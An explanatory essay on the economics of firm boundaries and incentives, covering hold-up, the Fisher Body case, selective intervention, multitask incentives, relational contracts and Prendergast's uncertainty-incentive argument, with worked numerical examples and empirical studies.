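An agent who handles claims quickly makes clients more likely to renew, and the insurer pays him commission on renewals. But if the insurer owns the client list, it can raise its prices or let its service get worse, and the agent will lose commission when clients leave, so he has less reason to look after them. If the agent owns the list, the insurer has less reason to spend money attracting clients whom he could later take elsewhere. Grossman and Hart predicted that agents would own the list where renewals depended heavily on their efforts.

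Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which customers renew often, but only about 12 per cent for life insurance, which they seldom switch. The economist Howard Marvel offered a different explanation for exclusive agents: insurers that advertise want to stop agents from passing the customers they attract to a cheaper rival. Grossman and Hart replied that this doesn't explain why life insurance is so different. The figures fit Grossman and Hart's theory but are only suggestive, because life and property insurance differ in many ways and nobody measured the investments that are supposed to explain the pattern. Antràs's *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global* reviews later research on international trade and describes that evidence as suggestive too.

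### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is the relationship between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) summarises the story, which Klein, Crawford and Alchian told and Klein later elaborated. In this story, Fisher had a ten-year contract to supply General Motors. When demand for its car bodies rose unexpectedly, Fisher refused to build its plants near General Motors' assembly plants and used inefficient methods, because the contract paid its costs plus a percentage. The situation became intolerable, and General Motors bought Fisher in 1926.

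For example, a 1917 agreement set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, so each $100 of unnecessary cost would have brought Fisher another $17.60 in profit.

Coase argued that the hold-up never happened. He found that Fisher hadn't located its plants far from those of General Motors, and he thought it most implausible that the Fisher brothers would have used inefficient methods. General Motors already owned 60 per cent of Fisher's shares when it bought the rest in 1926. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) dates the purchase of that 60 per cent to 1919 and describes the companies' relationship before the 1926 merger as one of trust. It argues that the merger improved the coordination of production and stocks. Helper, MacDuffie and Sabel suggest that the merger helped the companies learn from each other, according to *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006).

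Coase had considered the general idea long before, in a letter from 1932. He wrote that a supplier with specialised equipment risked having its only customer force down the price, and that this risk might lead the customer to make the product itself. But the businessmen he spoke to were unimpressed. They told him that the customer could, for instance, buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. A. O. Smith made car frames in Milwaukee with highly specialised equipment and shipped them hundreds of miles to General Motors, its main customer. The two companies got on well for decades. These examples are evidence against the need for a merger, but weaker evidence against Grossman and Hart, who would count the purchase of the equipment as a change of ownership.

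Benjamin Klein didn't accept Coase's conclusion. *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (Peter Klein, 2007) quotes his claim that Fisher held up General Motors in 1922. General Motors already owned most of Fisher's shares by then, so a holdup would suggest that the shares had not given it effective control.

Even if no hold-up took place, General Motors may have bought shares because it feared one. Coase largely accepted a historical account in which GM's executives felt they couldn't risk the Fishers refusing to renew their contract on acceptable terms. A firm that buys its supplier before a hold-up happens will leave no record of one for historians to find. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it also makes the case weaker evidence than economists have taken it to be. Coase may have helped to make the case famous. According to *The holdup game* (2020), he recalled that it had attracted little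 interest until he criticised the argument at a conference in 1987.

### Could a cleverer contract replace ownership?

The theory assumes that people can't describe next year's decisions well enough to put them in a contract, but can predict how much they will earn from bargaining over them. Hart and Moore saw no inconsistency in this. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that rational parties with this much foresight should be able to solve the hold-up problem with a more complex contract.

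For example, the contract could give the shop an option to buy the improved software for £80,000. The improvement is worth £100,000 if the studio has done the work properly and nothing if it hasn't, so the shop should buy it only in the first case. The studio would then earn as much as if it owned the code. A judge would only need to check whether the shop had used its option, not assess the software.

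Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that contracts of this kind don't work if the parties can't rule out renegotiation. The shop could let the option expire and then offer £50,000. A studio with no other buyer would do better to accept than to keep software it can't use. Expecting this, it wouldn't invest. The two sides could promise never to renegotiate, but once the option had expired they would both gain by breaking that promise. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

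Williamson complained instead that the theory concentrates on investment before the facts are known and neglects the waste that comes afterwards. In Grossman and Hart's model, renegotiation is free, but in the Californian paving contracts, haggling and disruption appear to have cost about a tenth of the winning bid.

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who get less retaliate by doing the work less well. Suppose the shop and the studio agree that the price of an upgrade will be between £50,000 and £80,000, depending on circumstances. The shop may think £50,000 is fair while the studio expects £80,000. If the shop pays £50,000, the studio may follow the letter of the contract but stop offering useful advice. A fixed price of £65,000 gives them less to argue about, but the upgrade won't happen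 if it turns out to cost the studio £70,000.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Buyers chose between a fixed-price contract and a flexible one with a range of prices, from which they would pick later. Sellers could then reduce the quality of what they delivered, at a small cost to themselves. They did so much more often under flexible contracts, and buyers frequently chose the fixed price even though it sometimes made trade impossible. If everyone had cared only about money, sellers would never have reduced quality, and the flexible contract would have been better.

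The experiment supports Hart and Moore's assumption about how people react to contracts. It doesn't test their earlier theory of ownership, because the buyers and sellers had no assets to allocate. But it suggests that leaving contract terms open has a drawback that would remain even if the parties could foresee everything that might happen.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

An owner may have the right to make a decision but know too little to make it well. In a 1997 paper, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide "formal authority" and the effective ability to decide "real authority". If the shop's owner approves whatever her web manager recommends because she has no way to judge it, she has formal authority and the manager has real authority.

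The owner could regain real authority by learning more about the website, but this may discourage the manager from learning about it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the model to human control over AI systems. They explain that an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal has both the right and the knowledge to intervene.

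Suppose researching a good redesign of the site would take effort that the manager values at £300. Having her design used would be worth £500 to her, because she would enjoy it and it would help her career. If the owner knows enough to choose a design herself, she will overrule the manager, who then gets nothing for her effort. The manager will do the research only if the chance of being overruled is below 40 per cent, because at 40 per cent her expected reward is £300, the same as the value of her effort.

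The manager's design would be worth £800 to the shop, and the owner's would be worth £1,000. If neither knows enough to choose a design, the site stays as it is and the shop gains nothing.

| Chance that the owner is informed and overrules | Does the manager do the research? | Average gain to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | £800 |
| 20% | Yes | £840 |
| 39% | Yes | £878 |
| 60% | No | £600 |
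| 80% | No | £800 |
| 100% | No | £1,000 |

A little knowledge helps the owner because she can sometimes improve on the manager's choice. But once she is likely enough to intervene, the manager stops doing research and the shop depends entirely on what the owner knows. An owner who is informed 60 per cent of the time does worse than one who knows nothing about websites. She would have to be informed roughly 88 per cent of the time to match the £878. These figures exclude the cost of her learning.

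The owner could instead promise not to interfere, but the manager may not believe her, because once she knows of a design worth £200 more to the shop, she will be tempted to use it. She could make the promise credible by staying uninformed, for example by taking on so many other responsibilities that she has no time to study the website.

The result depends on the manager and the owner wanting different things. If the manager only wanted the shop to do well, she wouldn't be disappointed when someone with a better design overruled her. She might still do less research, though, because she would have less reason to work out a design that the owner was likely to find anyway.

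## Why are incentives weaker inside firms than in markets?

If a shop owner promises not to overrule her web manager, the manager may not believe her. She would face the same problem on a larger scale if she bought the whole studio and promised to leave it alone. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, used this problem to explain why a firm can't give its own divisions incentives as strong as the market's.

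Williamson asked why firms don't keep merging until one enormous firm does everything. Suppose the shop buys the studio, tells its former owner to carry on as before and keep the studio's profits, and intervenes only when doing so makes the two businesses better off in total. Williamson called this selective intervention. If it worked, the merged firm would do as well as two separate firms most of the time, and better whenever the two businesses needed to coordinate. Almost any two firms could then gain by merging.

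Coase's explanation, that the owners of large firms make more mistakes, doesn't solve the puzzle, because the shop could let the studio make any decision the shop would handle badly. Williamson at first blamed the garbling of messages as they pass through layers of management, citing an experiment by F. C. Bartlett in which eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch and an owl turned into a cat. He later saw that this explanation has the same weakness, since a firm that intervenes selectively doesn't need to send every decision to the top.

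### A promise the owner can't keep

Williamson looked closely at the case where the studio's owner also runs it. After the sale, the former owner manages the studio, keeps its profits, and has to follow any instructions the shop gives.

He no longer has much reason to look after the code. Suppose he could save £10,000 this year by skipping tests and repairs, but this would reduce the code's value by £30,000. He would lose £20,000 overall if he owned the code, but as its manager he gains £10,000 and the shop loses £30,000. The shop could pay to inspect his work, which it didn't have to do when he owned the code. Concern for his reputation might also restrain him, though not if he can make enough money before he leaves.

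The shop is also tempted to shift the manager's profit to itself, because it now controls the accounts. Suppose the studio charges the shop £200,000 a year and has costs of £150,000, leaving the manager £50,000. The shop could cut the internal price by 10 per cent and charge the studio £20,000 for head office costs, which would leave him £10,000. An independent studio could respond by taking its code elsewhere, but the manager can't because he no longer owns the code. Williamson therefore advised a seller in this position to demand a high price for the business upfront and put little faith in promises about later profits.

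A salary eases both problems. The manager gains nothing by letting the code deteriorate, and the shop can't reduce his pay by adjusting the accounts. But he has less reason to cut costs or find improvements. On this view, firms use weak incentives because strong ones invite abuse on both sides, and they accept the loss of effort when close coordination is worth more.

Williamson gave several examples, which he called merely suggestive. In one, Tenneco, a conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought the much smaller Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980. Tenneco agreed to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered its oil explorers special salaries and bonuses. But Tenneco's vice president for administration said the conglomerate had to pay everyone by the same standard. By October 1981, Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its explorers, and Tenneco could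 no longer keep it as a distinct unit. Independent producers had offered these people royalties on the oil they found, which the large oil companies were unwilling or unable to match.

Around 1900, some New England manufacturers tried to keep strong incentives inside the factory. They supplied the floor space, machines and materials, and paid "inside contractors" a negotiated piece rate to hire workers and make the product. The contractors took poor care of the machines. They also held back better methods until they had agreed on their next contract, presumably because the firm would otherwise have cut the rate. When contractors earned more than the owners thought proper, the owners tried to recover the money at the next renewal.

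If the studio already had salaried managers, the shop would weaken incentives less by buying it. Williamson suggested that promotions might then depend more on office politics, but he thought this effect more speculative and probably weaker. He also expected firms to be more forgiving than markets. The shop can drop an outside supplier of standard goods at the first failure, whereas employees expect an inquiry and a second chance.

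In *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, Crémer (2010) found that in the solutions economists have proposed, the principal can still act after signing the contract and can't commit to behaving as she would if the firms were separate. In older models of incentives, by contrast, she writes the contract and then leaves the agent to act.

Incentives can still be weaker inside a firm when the owner has good intentions. In Crémer's 1995 model, an agent works hard partly to show that he is competent. If the studio's project fails, an outside customer can't tell whether the studio was incompetent or unlucky, so it finds another supplier. An owner who works closely with the studio's manager may know that he is talented and keep him on. Keeping him is sensible once the project has failed, but a manager who expects to be kept has less reason to prevent the failure.

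A contract between separate firms can't easily reproduce how a single firm works either. Williamson argued that reimbursing an independent studio's costs and inspecting its books wouldn't work as well for the shop as running the studio itself. An independent studio has a reason to spend the shop's money on training and equipment that will help it win other customers. Its staff also have little reason to help the shop's auditors, because the studio would lose money if the auditors rejected a cost.

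Peter Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, notes that Williamson's explanation isn't universally accepted and prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation. Managers may also be able to make intervention harder for themselves. *More on Selective Intervention*, a blog post, describes how selective intervention made it difficult for the hearing-aid maker Oticon to sustain a very flat, decentralised organisation, and suggests that steep hierarchies, unions and concern for reputation may all restrain top managers.

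### Who should own the van?

Holmstrom and Milgrom explained weak incentives without relying on broken promises. In their Proposition 2, a worker divides his attention between producing output, which the firm can measure, and caring for an asset whose value is hard to measure. The asset's owner gains or loses when its value changes.

Suppose a driver delivers the shop's orders. Delivering for t₁ hours a day earns 60t₁ − 3t₁² pounds, and looking after the van for t₂ hours adds 48t₂ − 6t₂² pounds to its value. The driver will happily work eight hours a day. If his total hours, t = t₁ + t₂, exceed eight, the extra work costs him the equivalent of 6(t − 8)² pounds.

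| Owner of the van | Driver's share of delivery income | Hours of deliveries | Hours of van care | Combined gain per day, before the cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | None | 6 | 2 | £324 |
| Shop | Half | 8.4 | 0 | £291 |
| Driver | None | 4 | 4 | £288 |
| Driver | Half | 6 | 3 | £336 |
| Driver | All | 7 | 2.5 | £342 |

If the shop owns the van, it should pay a flat wage and tell the driver to spend two hours on the van. As in Proposition 1, any bonus for the measured work would make him neglect the rest.

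If the driver owns the van, a flat fee causes the opposite problem. He spends too long on the van because he gains from every improvement to it and nothing from deliveries. A share of the delivery income reduces this imbalance. If he keeps all of the income, he divides his time in the best possible way and works an hour and a half longer than the employee. He could then pay the shop a fixed daily sum that leaves both better off.

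But the owner-driver also bears more risk. If he receives a share α of delivery income, the risk costs him ½r(α²σₓ² + σᵥ²), where r again measures his dislike of risk, and σₓ² and σᵥ² measure how much luck affects deliveries and the van's value. Suppose luck in deliveries costs him £12 a day at a full share, and therefore £3 at a half share, while uncertainty about the van's value costs him £5 at any share. A half share then leaves a gain of £328, which is still more than the £315 from employment. If uncertainty about the van's value cost him £20 instead, even the best possible share would leave less than £315, and the shop should own the van and employ him.

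Employment therefore becomes more attractive if the driver dislikes risk more, output is measured less precisely or the asset's value is less predictable. None of these changes reduces the £324, because the employee's pay is fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the two activities competed less closely for the driver's effort, an employee might earn some commission, but always at a lower rate than a contractor.

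This argument holds even if the van isn't specialised, because it depends on how easily the firm can measure the work. Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership depends instead on investments made before bargaining. The asset can also be intangible, such as the goodwill of the shop's customers, which a seller may build up or use up while chasing this month's sales.

### Ownership, pay and freedom as a package

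The table also shows why a firm may do badly if it copies only one feature of a market contract. Employment produces a gain of £324. Giving the driver half the delivery income lowers the gain to £291, and giving him the van without a share of the income lowers it to £288. Giving him both raises it to £336 before the cost of risk. A manager who tried each change separately might conclude that neither was a good idea.

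Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, added a third element, freedom from direct control. They explored the hypothesis that strong performance pay, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct control complement one another as ways to motivate people. If so, jobs with one of the three should tend to have the others. The salesman with a sideline fits this pattern, since the shop could give him more freedom if he earned a high enough commission. The owner-driver likewise needs little supervision because he loses money if he neglects the van or misses deliveries.

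This helps explain why the three arrangements in the first section are familiar bundles even though the law allows many other combinations. But finding the three features of a bundle together doesn't prove that each strengthens the others, because firms might also choose all three when output is easy to measure.

### Promises that no court will enforce

An employer can also promise a bonus for work that cannot be proved in court, and keep the promise. Economists call such an informal agreement a relational contract if both sides keep it because they value the continuing relationship. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) showed in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that ownership affects which promises people will keep.

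Suppose the studio delivers an upgrade to the shop every month. An excellent upgrade is worth £10,000 to the shop and an ordinary one £4,000, while another retailer would pay £2,000 for either. If the studio owns the code, and the two bargain each month and split the gain equally, the shop pays £6,000 for an excellent upgrade and £3,000 for an ordinary one. The studio gets only half the extra value of excellent work, so it puts in too little effort. The shop would like to promise the studio the full £6,000 difference.

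Suppose the extra effort makes the two sides £450 a month better off in total. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to monthly bargaining and never trust each other again. If £1 a month for the rest of the relationship is worth £10 to them today, breaking the agreement loses them £4,500 between them. The promise is credible only if this loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

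If the shop owns the code, it can refuse to pay the £6,000 bonus and still use the excellent upgrade. The £6,000 it saves is more than £4,500, so its promise isn't credible. If the studio owns the code, the shop still has to bargain for the upgrade after breaking its promise, and would pay £3,000 more for an excellent upgrade than for an ordinary one. Refusing the bonus then saves it only £3,000, so the promise is credible, although the two sides know exactly the same things about the work.

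More formally, an agreement can last if

T ≤ (S − S₀)/r

where T is the total temptation of both sides to break it, S is their combined gain per period while they cooperate, S₀ is what they would get after a breach, and r is the interest rate per period. Here r is 10 per cent a month, which may include the chance that the relationship will end anyway. Ownership changes T. If they were more patient and valued £1 a month at £14, they would have £6,300 to lose, and the promise would be credible whoever owned the code.

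This gives another reason why incentives are weak inside firms. Baker and colleagues predict that, when strong incentives are desirable, employees will get smaller performance bonuses than otherwise similar contractors. Researchers could check this using payroll records, but the total strength of someone's incentives is much harder to measure.

The model also supports Williamson's claim about selective intervention. Suppose the shop buys the code and promises to pay exactly what monthly bargaining would have produced. It can then save £3,000 by refusing the extra payment for an excellent upgrade. It loses nothing by doing so, because at worst it sells the code back and returns to monthly bargaining, which is no worse than keeping the promise. In *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) also concluded that a firm can't reproduce the market's payoffs, even with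 informal promises.

Sometimes a promise is easier to keep inside a firm. Suppose the price another retailer would pay for an upgrade swings widely from month to month. An independent studio will be tempted to break the agreement when that price is high, and the shop will be tempted when it is low. If the shop owns the code, neither can gain from the swings. Baker and colleagues suggest this may be why businesses so often say they bought a supplier to secure their supplies, a motive that had puzzled economists. The shop's ownership also removes the studio's reason to overinvest in its bargaining position, a danger Grossman and Hart had identified.

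The calculation assumes that one broken promise ends trust for good. If people forgive broken promises, the shop has less to lose by breaking one, so fewer of its promises are credible. But other employees may hear about the unpaid bonus and stop trusting the shop too, which would give it more reason to keep its promise.

### Sales forces and restaurants

Some manufacturers of electronic components employ their own salespeople in one district and use independent representatives in another. Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise a study of this choice by Anderson and Schmittlein. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales, for example because people sold in teams. Except for confidential information, the features that Williamson's theory emphasises, such as company-specific training, did not have a significant effect.

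In separate work, Anderson found that companies relied more on employees when tasks other than selling, such as promoting new products, were important. A representative paid on commission has little reason to spend time on these tasks.

The findings fit Proposition 2 if part of a salesperson's job is to build goodwill that nobody can measure. They also fit the earlier argument for banning sidelines when performance is hard to measure. Independent representatives may sell competing products, and a manufacturer can more easily stop employees from doing so. Proposition 2 assumes that the agent dislikes risk, which is less convincing when the representative is itself a large firm, though Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that imperfect measurement can have the same effect without that assumption. The evidence is also about managers' perceptions, and managers who already employed their salespeople may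 have kept poorer records of individual sales.

Fast-food chains allow a closer comparison, because their company-owned and franchised restaurants are so alike. In 1991, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants. Holmstrom and Milgrom reported that franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, from which they paid their costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit.

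Differences between restaurants or the people who run them could easily explain a small difference in pay, but the jump from nothing to 90 per cent is harder to explain that way. Proposition 2 predicts that jump when the asset changes hands. A franchisee who will one day sell the restaurant has a reason to keep the kitchen in good condition, so he also needs a strong reason to sell burgers. A salaried manager given the same share of sales might let the kitchen deteriorate. But companies choose which restaurants to franchise, and salaried managers may still work hard for a promotion. Franchisees also follow detailed rules about the menu and the brand, so they have less freedom than the 1994 theory suggests.

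### When saving money does harm

Ownership gives a contractor a strong reason to cut costs, but this is useful only if the cuts don't damage something the contract leaves out. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this argument to private prisons. In their model, which extends Grossman and Hart's theory, a private operator holds the residual control rights over the prison and keeps any savings. A public manager needs the government's approval for changes and gets less of the benefit, so he has less reason to look for savings.

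Suppose a company runs a prison for a fixed annual fee. It could save £300,000 by reorganising the laundry, which harms nobody, and £400,000 by hiring less experienced guards, which makes the prison more violent. The contract specifies the number of guards but can't describe good judgement in a fight. If the extra violence does £600,000 worth of harm, this outweighs the £400,000 saving, but the company hires the less experienced guards anyway because it doesn't bear the harm.

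This isn't enough to show that the government should run the prison. A public manager might leave both the guards and the laundry as they are. In that case, private operation is still £100,000 better, because the company's two changes save £700,000 and do £600,000 worth of harm. If the harm were £900,000, public operation would be £200,000 better, even though the public manager had found no savings.

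The company also has a stronger reason to improve quality if it can negotiate a higher fee for the improvement. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favoured public provision most where cost-cutting could do serious damage that a contract couldn't prevent and where improvements in quality mattered less. Their model doesn't establish how much harm private prisons do, which depends partly on how well governments write and enforce their contracts. A government can safely leave more of the cost-cutting to a contractor if it can check guards' training and records of violence as well as the bill.

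## When does uncertainty favour paying for outcomes over giving instructions?

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argued that uncertainty about the work can favour strong incentives. The multitask model suggests weak ones for open-ended work, because strong incentives lead people to neglect whatever the measure misses. Prendergast's example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so head office makes most of the decisions there, checks what the project manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit. The standard theory would predict weaker incentives in Armenia, because luck affects profits more there.

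### Paying someone to choose well

Suppose a salesman can spend the month either at trade fairs or visiting existing customers. Each option is equally likely to bring in £1,000 plus s or £1,000 minus s. He knows how much each would bring in, but the shop knows only the odds. He would also enjoy one option more, by an amount worth £40 to him, but the shop doesn't know which one.

If the shop pays him for working hard, which it can observe, he chooses the option he enjoys. He brings in £1,000 on average and gets £40 of enjoyment. If he instead pays the shop a fixed fee and keeps everything he brings in, he chooses the more profitable option. The chance that at least one option turns out well is three in four, so he brings in £1,000 + s/2 on average. When the two are equally profitable he picks his favourite, so his enjoyment averages £30. He works equally hard under both arrangements, but measuring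 his results costs £190 more than watching his effort.

| Swing in value (s) | Combined gain if the shop pays for effort | Combined gain if the shop pays for results |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £1,040 | £890 |
| £400 | £1,040 | £1,040 |
| £800 | £1,040 | £1,240 |

Paying for results becomes better once s exceeds £400. Prendergast derived a similar threshold for two options whose values follow a normal distribution. Output pay is better if

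σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

where σ is the standard deviation of each option's value, m_y and m_e are the costs of measuring output and effort, and B is what the worker's favourite option is worth to him. The left side is the average gain from choosing the better option instead of either one at random. With the costs in the example, the threshold is a standard deviation of about £372.

If the shop already knew that trade fairs brought in £400 more on average, it could send the salesman to them. At s = £400, letting him choose would then add only £100 to sales instead of £200. The company is in this position in Canada. But if he had three equally promising options instead of two, the threshold would fall from £400 to about £273, because the best of three is better on average than the best of two. Prendergast concluded that complex jobs should have more output pay, whereas economists usually take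 the multitask model to imply the opposite.

The shop could ask the salesman which option is better, but he has a reason to recommend his favourite. Prendergast modelled a version with three options in which the worker proposes two, his own favourite and the most profitable, and the firm picks one at random. Asking the worker roughly doubles the uncertainty needed to justify output pay, but enough uncertainty still justifies it.

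Paying for effort also works better when the worker wants what the firm wants. If the salesman's favourite option were the most profitable one half the time and unrelated to profit the other half, the threshold would rise to £780. An employer can therefore give loyal staff a lot of discretion while paying them a salary. Prendergast found that with moderate uncertainty, a firm may do best to rule out the least promising options, let the worker choose among the rest and still pay for effort. The shop's web manager is in much the same position.

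### Who finds out what to do?

In the standard one-task formula, B′/(1 + rC″σ²), the best rate of pay for results falls as uncertainty rises. The formula assumes that B′, the value of a little more effort, does not depend on uncertainty. Prendergast's prediction differs because he dropped that assumption. In his model, effort includes choosing what to work on, and choosing well is worth more when the options differ more.

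Prendergast also assumed that the worker doesn't mind risk, but this only removes the opposing effect. If the worker does mind risk, both effects operate, and Prendergast claimed only that the one he identified might be larger.

The two theories are partly about different kinds of uncertainty. A rail strike might keep people away from a trade fair and hurt the salesman's results, and the risk of such unforeseeable events is a reason to tie less of his pay to results. Tying more of it to results makes sense when he has useful knowledge, such as which customers are about to place large orders. Michael Raith's 2008 model of performance measurement includes both kinds of uncertainty. The agent has specific knowledge, which is impractical to pass on to the principal, and the principal can pay for effort, output or both. Paying for effort protects the agent from risk, but only paying for output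 gives him a reason to use what he knows, so the principal generally does best with a mixture.

In Simon's model of employment, uncertainty instead made the ability to give instructions more valuable, because the shop itself learned each morning which job was worth £100. In Prendergast's model only the worker learns which action is best, so instructions would waste what he knows. The better arrangement therefore depends on who will find out what to do, as well as on how uncertain the work is.

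Prendergast also considered work where neither side knows in advance what will need doing. He suggested that a new firm might pay for output because its plans change so often that it would have to keep rewriting a contract based on effort. This is a good reason not to buy the work as a series of fixed tasks, but a weaker argument against employment, since an employee has already agreed to accept new instructions at the same wage.

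### Known conduct and measurable results

The management scholar William Ouchi reached a similar view in 1979. He argued that an organisation's methods of control depend on whether managers understand how the work produces results and whether they can measure those results. Managers of a tin-can factory know what each worker should be doing, so they can check that it is being done. A boutique owner may not be able to say what makes a good saleswoman, but she can judge her staff by their sales.

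Kathleen Eisenhardt connected this idea with the economic theory of principals and agents in papers from 1985 and 1989. She called a task programmable if the employer can specify the right conduct in advance. She expected employers to pay for conduct when tasks were programmable, and for outcomes when outcomes were easy to measure. In her 1985 study of retail stores, programmability helped predict whether sales staff earned a salary or a commission.

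| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The employer knows the right conduct** | Check the work or pay for results, whichever is cheaper (packing standard orders) | Give instructions and check that people follow them (storing food safely) |
| **The employer doesn't know the right conduct** | Let the worker decide and pay for results (running a branch in an unfamiliar country) | Choose people carefully, train them and rely on shared aims (research into new products) |

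Prendergast's argument is about moving down the left-hand column. His model is much less informative about the bottom right-hand cell, where the employer can neither tell people what to do nor reward their work accurately. Ouchi's example of this case was a research laboratory, and he called the remedy "clan" control. The organisation selects people who share its values, or teaches them to, and then trusts their judgement. This resembles Simon's later point about identification. Clan control is slow to establish because newcomers have to absorb the values from colleagues who stay long enough to pass them on. A manager may also take years to discover that a researcher was wasting time.

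### What employers do when work is uncertain

The standard theory predicts that people in riskier settings will have weaker incentives, and Prendergast reviewed studies that tested this. Of eleven studies of executives and stock options, three found weaker incentives, three found stronger ones and five found no significant relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for part of the crop, found that the sharecroppers kept a larger share when returns were riskier. Of five studies of whether firms franchised their outlets or kept sales in-house, three found that franchising was more common where risk was higher and two found no relationship.

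One of the farming studies, Rao (1971), shows why the worker's choices matter. It compared rice and tobacco farmers in Andhra Pradesh, India. Tobacco was the riskier crop, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep everything they grew. They could respond to changing prices by planting more or less land. Rice farmers had few such choices, because their land was usually unsuitable for anything else.

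These patterns have other possible explanations. Farmers who don't mind risk may choose risky crops and also accept riskier contracts. In *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, Roider offers another reason why risk might favour delegation. A cautious agent who controls later decisions can use them to reduce his own risk, which may make him more willing to put effort into the project at the start.

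A better test of Prendergast's theory would measure how much discretion workers have. Foss and Laursen (2005), in *Performance pay, delegation and multitasking under uncertainty and innovativeness*, used a 1996 survey of 993 Danish firms with more than 30 employees. They measured uncertainty by how new a firm's products were, how much competition had increased and how much profits varied in its industry. About 20 per cent of the firms had more than half their workforce on performance pay. After allowing for size and sector, firms that had launched a product new to the world were 12.9 percentage points more likely to have this much performance pay than firms with no new products, and firms whose new products were new only to themselves were 5.7 points more likely. Performance pay was also more common where profits varied more, but not where competition had increased.

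If delegation explained these differences, they should disappear when comparing firms that delegate equally. In Foss and Laursen's main analysis, the 12.9-point difference fell only to 11.9. In a second analysis, which treated delegation and performance pay as linked decisions, the effect of varied profits became insignificant, as Prendergast's theory predicts, but the effect of world-first products did not. This analysis discarded information about how many workers each practice covered. The study is better evidence that uncertainty and performance pay are linked than that delegation explains the link. Innovation is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since firms may use performance pay to encourage it.

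In *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, DeVaro and Kurtulus (2010) used the 1998 Workplace Employee Relations Survey of British workplaces. They found that riskier workplaces gave workers more authority, and that workers with more authority had more incentive pay. They also found the standard negative relationship between risk and incentives, which became stronger once they accounted for authority. One would expect this if both theories are right, because delegation hides part of the effect of risk. But they cautioned in the working-paper version (2011) that some of their estimates were imprecise.

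Both surveys mostly measured uncertainty that came from outside the job. Ben-Ner, Kong and Lluis (2011), in *Uncertainty, Task Environment, and Organization Design*, measured uncertainty in the job itself, using data on 530 Minnesota firms from the mid-1990s. They counted a job as uncertain if its tasks were complex, varied and not routine. Such jobs came with more delegation, and were linked to stronger incentives only through that delegation. Volatility in the firm's market had little effect on delegation or incentives. This fits Prendergast's argument more closely, because a waiter may know what a difficult customer wants but has no special knowledge of next year's demand for restaurant meals.

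### When the measure misses too much

The evidence that discretion and performance pay go together is fairly consistent. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* lists seven studies, covering groups from American bank-branch managers to Italian manufacturing workers, and in all of them workers had less performance pay when their supervisors had more authority. *The Relationship Between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations* (Prasad and DeVaro, 2013) found that the two also went together on average in British workplaces. This was true of simpler jobs, but in complex jobs, workers with more discretion tended to have less performance pay.

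This contradicts Prendergast's prediction about complex jobs if the employer can measure results equally well in all of them. He recognised that his conclusion depended on good measures. The manager in Armenia might falsify the accounts to keep a failing project going because he enjoys running it. If he could do this just as easily in Canada, output pay would still become worthwhile, but at a somewhat higher level of uncertainty. But if unfamiliar accounting makes falsification easier in Armenia, output pay may become less attractive as uncertainty rises.

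Suppose the salesman can also win sales by promising discounts that the shop will have to honour next year, and that these do more damage when uncertainty is greater because the shop finds it harder to spot a bad deal. If each extra £1 of s adds 20p of damage, the threshold rises from £400 to £667. If it adds 50p or more, paying for results is never worthwhile, because the damage grows at least as fast as the gain from his better choices.

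Prendergast gives the example of a surgeon whose pay depends on how few patients die. She could improve her figures by turning away the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice if she did this with appendectomies, but would find it harder to judge her decisions in experimental surgery. So in experimental surgery, her hospital has more reason to rely on her judgement instead of paying her by the death rate.

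Prendergast and the multitask model can therefore both be right. Uncertainty about what to do is a reason to let the best-informed person decide, but it justifies paying that person by results only if the measure captures most of what matters. A tobacco farmer's crop probably does, at least over one season, though he may still exhaust the soil. Monthly sales are a poorer measure of a web manager's work, because they leave out returns, goodwill and the warehouse system. The shop can still give her plenty of discretion, but it should pay her mainly by salary and keep the right to step in.

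### What comes with an open-ended target

Some people have strong incentives to increase profit or sales without limit, but those who hire or finance them seldom rely on incentives alone.

A franchisee has a stake in both the restaurant's sales and its resale value. But he could still profit from serving stale food to motorists who will never return, and the other restaurants in the chain would bear much of the damage to the chain's reputation. This is one reason the chain sets detailed rules, which it can enforce by inspecting the restaurant and ending the franchise if the owner breaks them.

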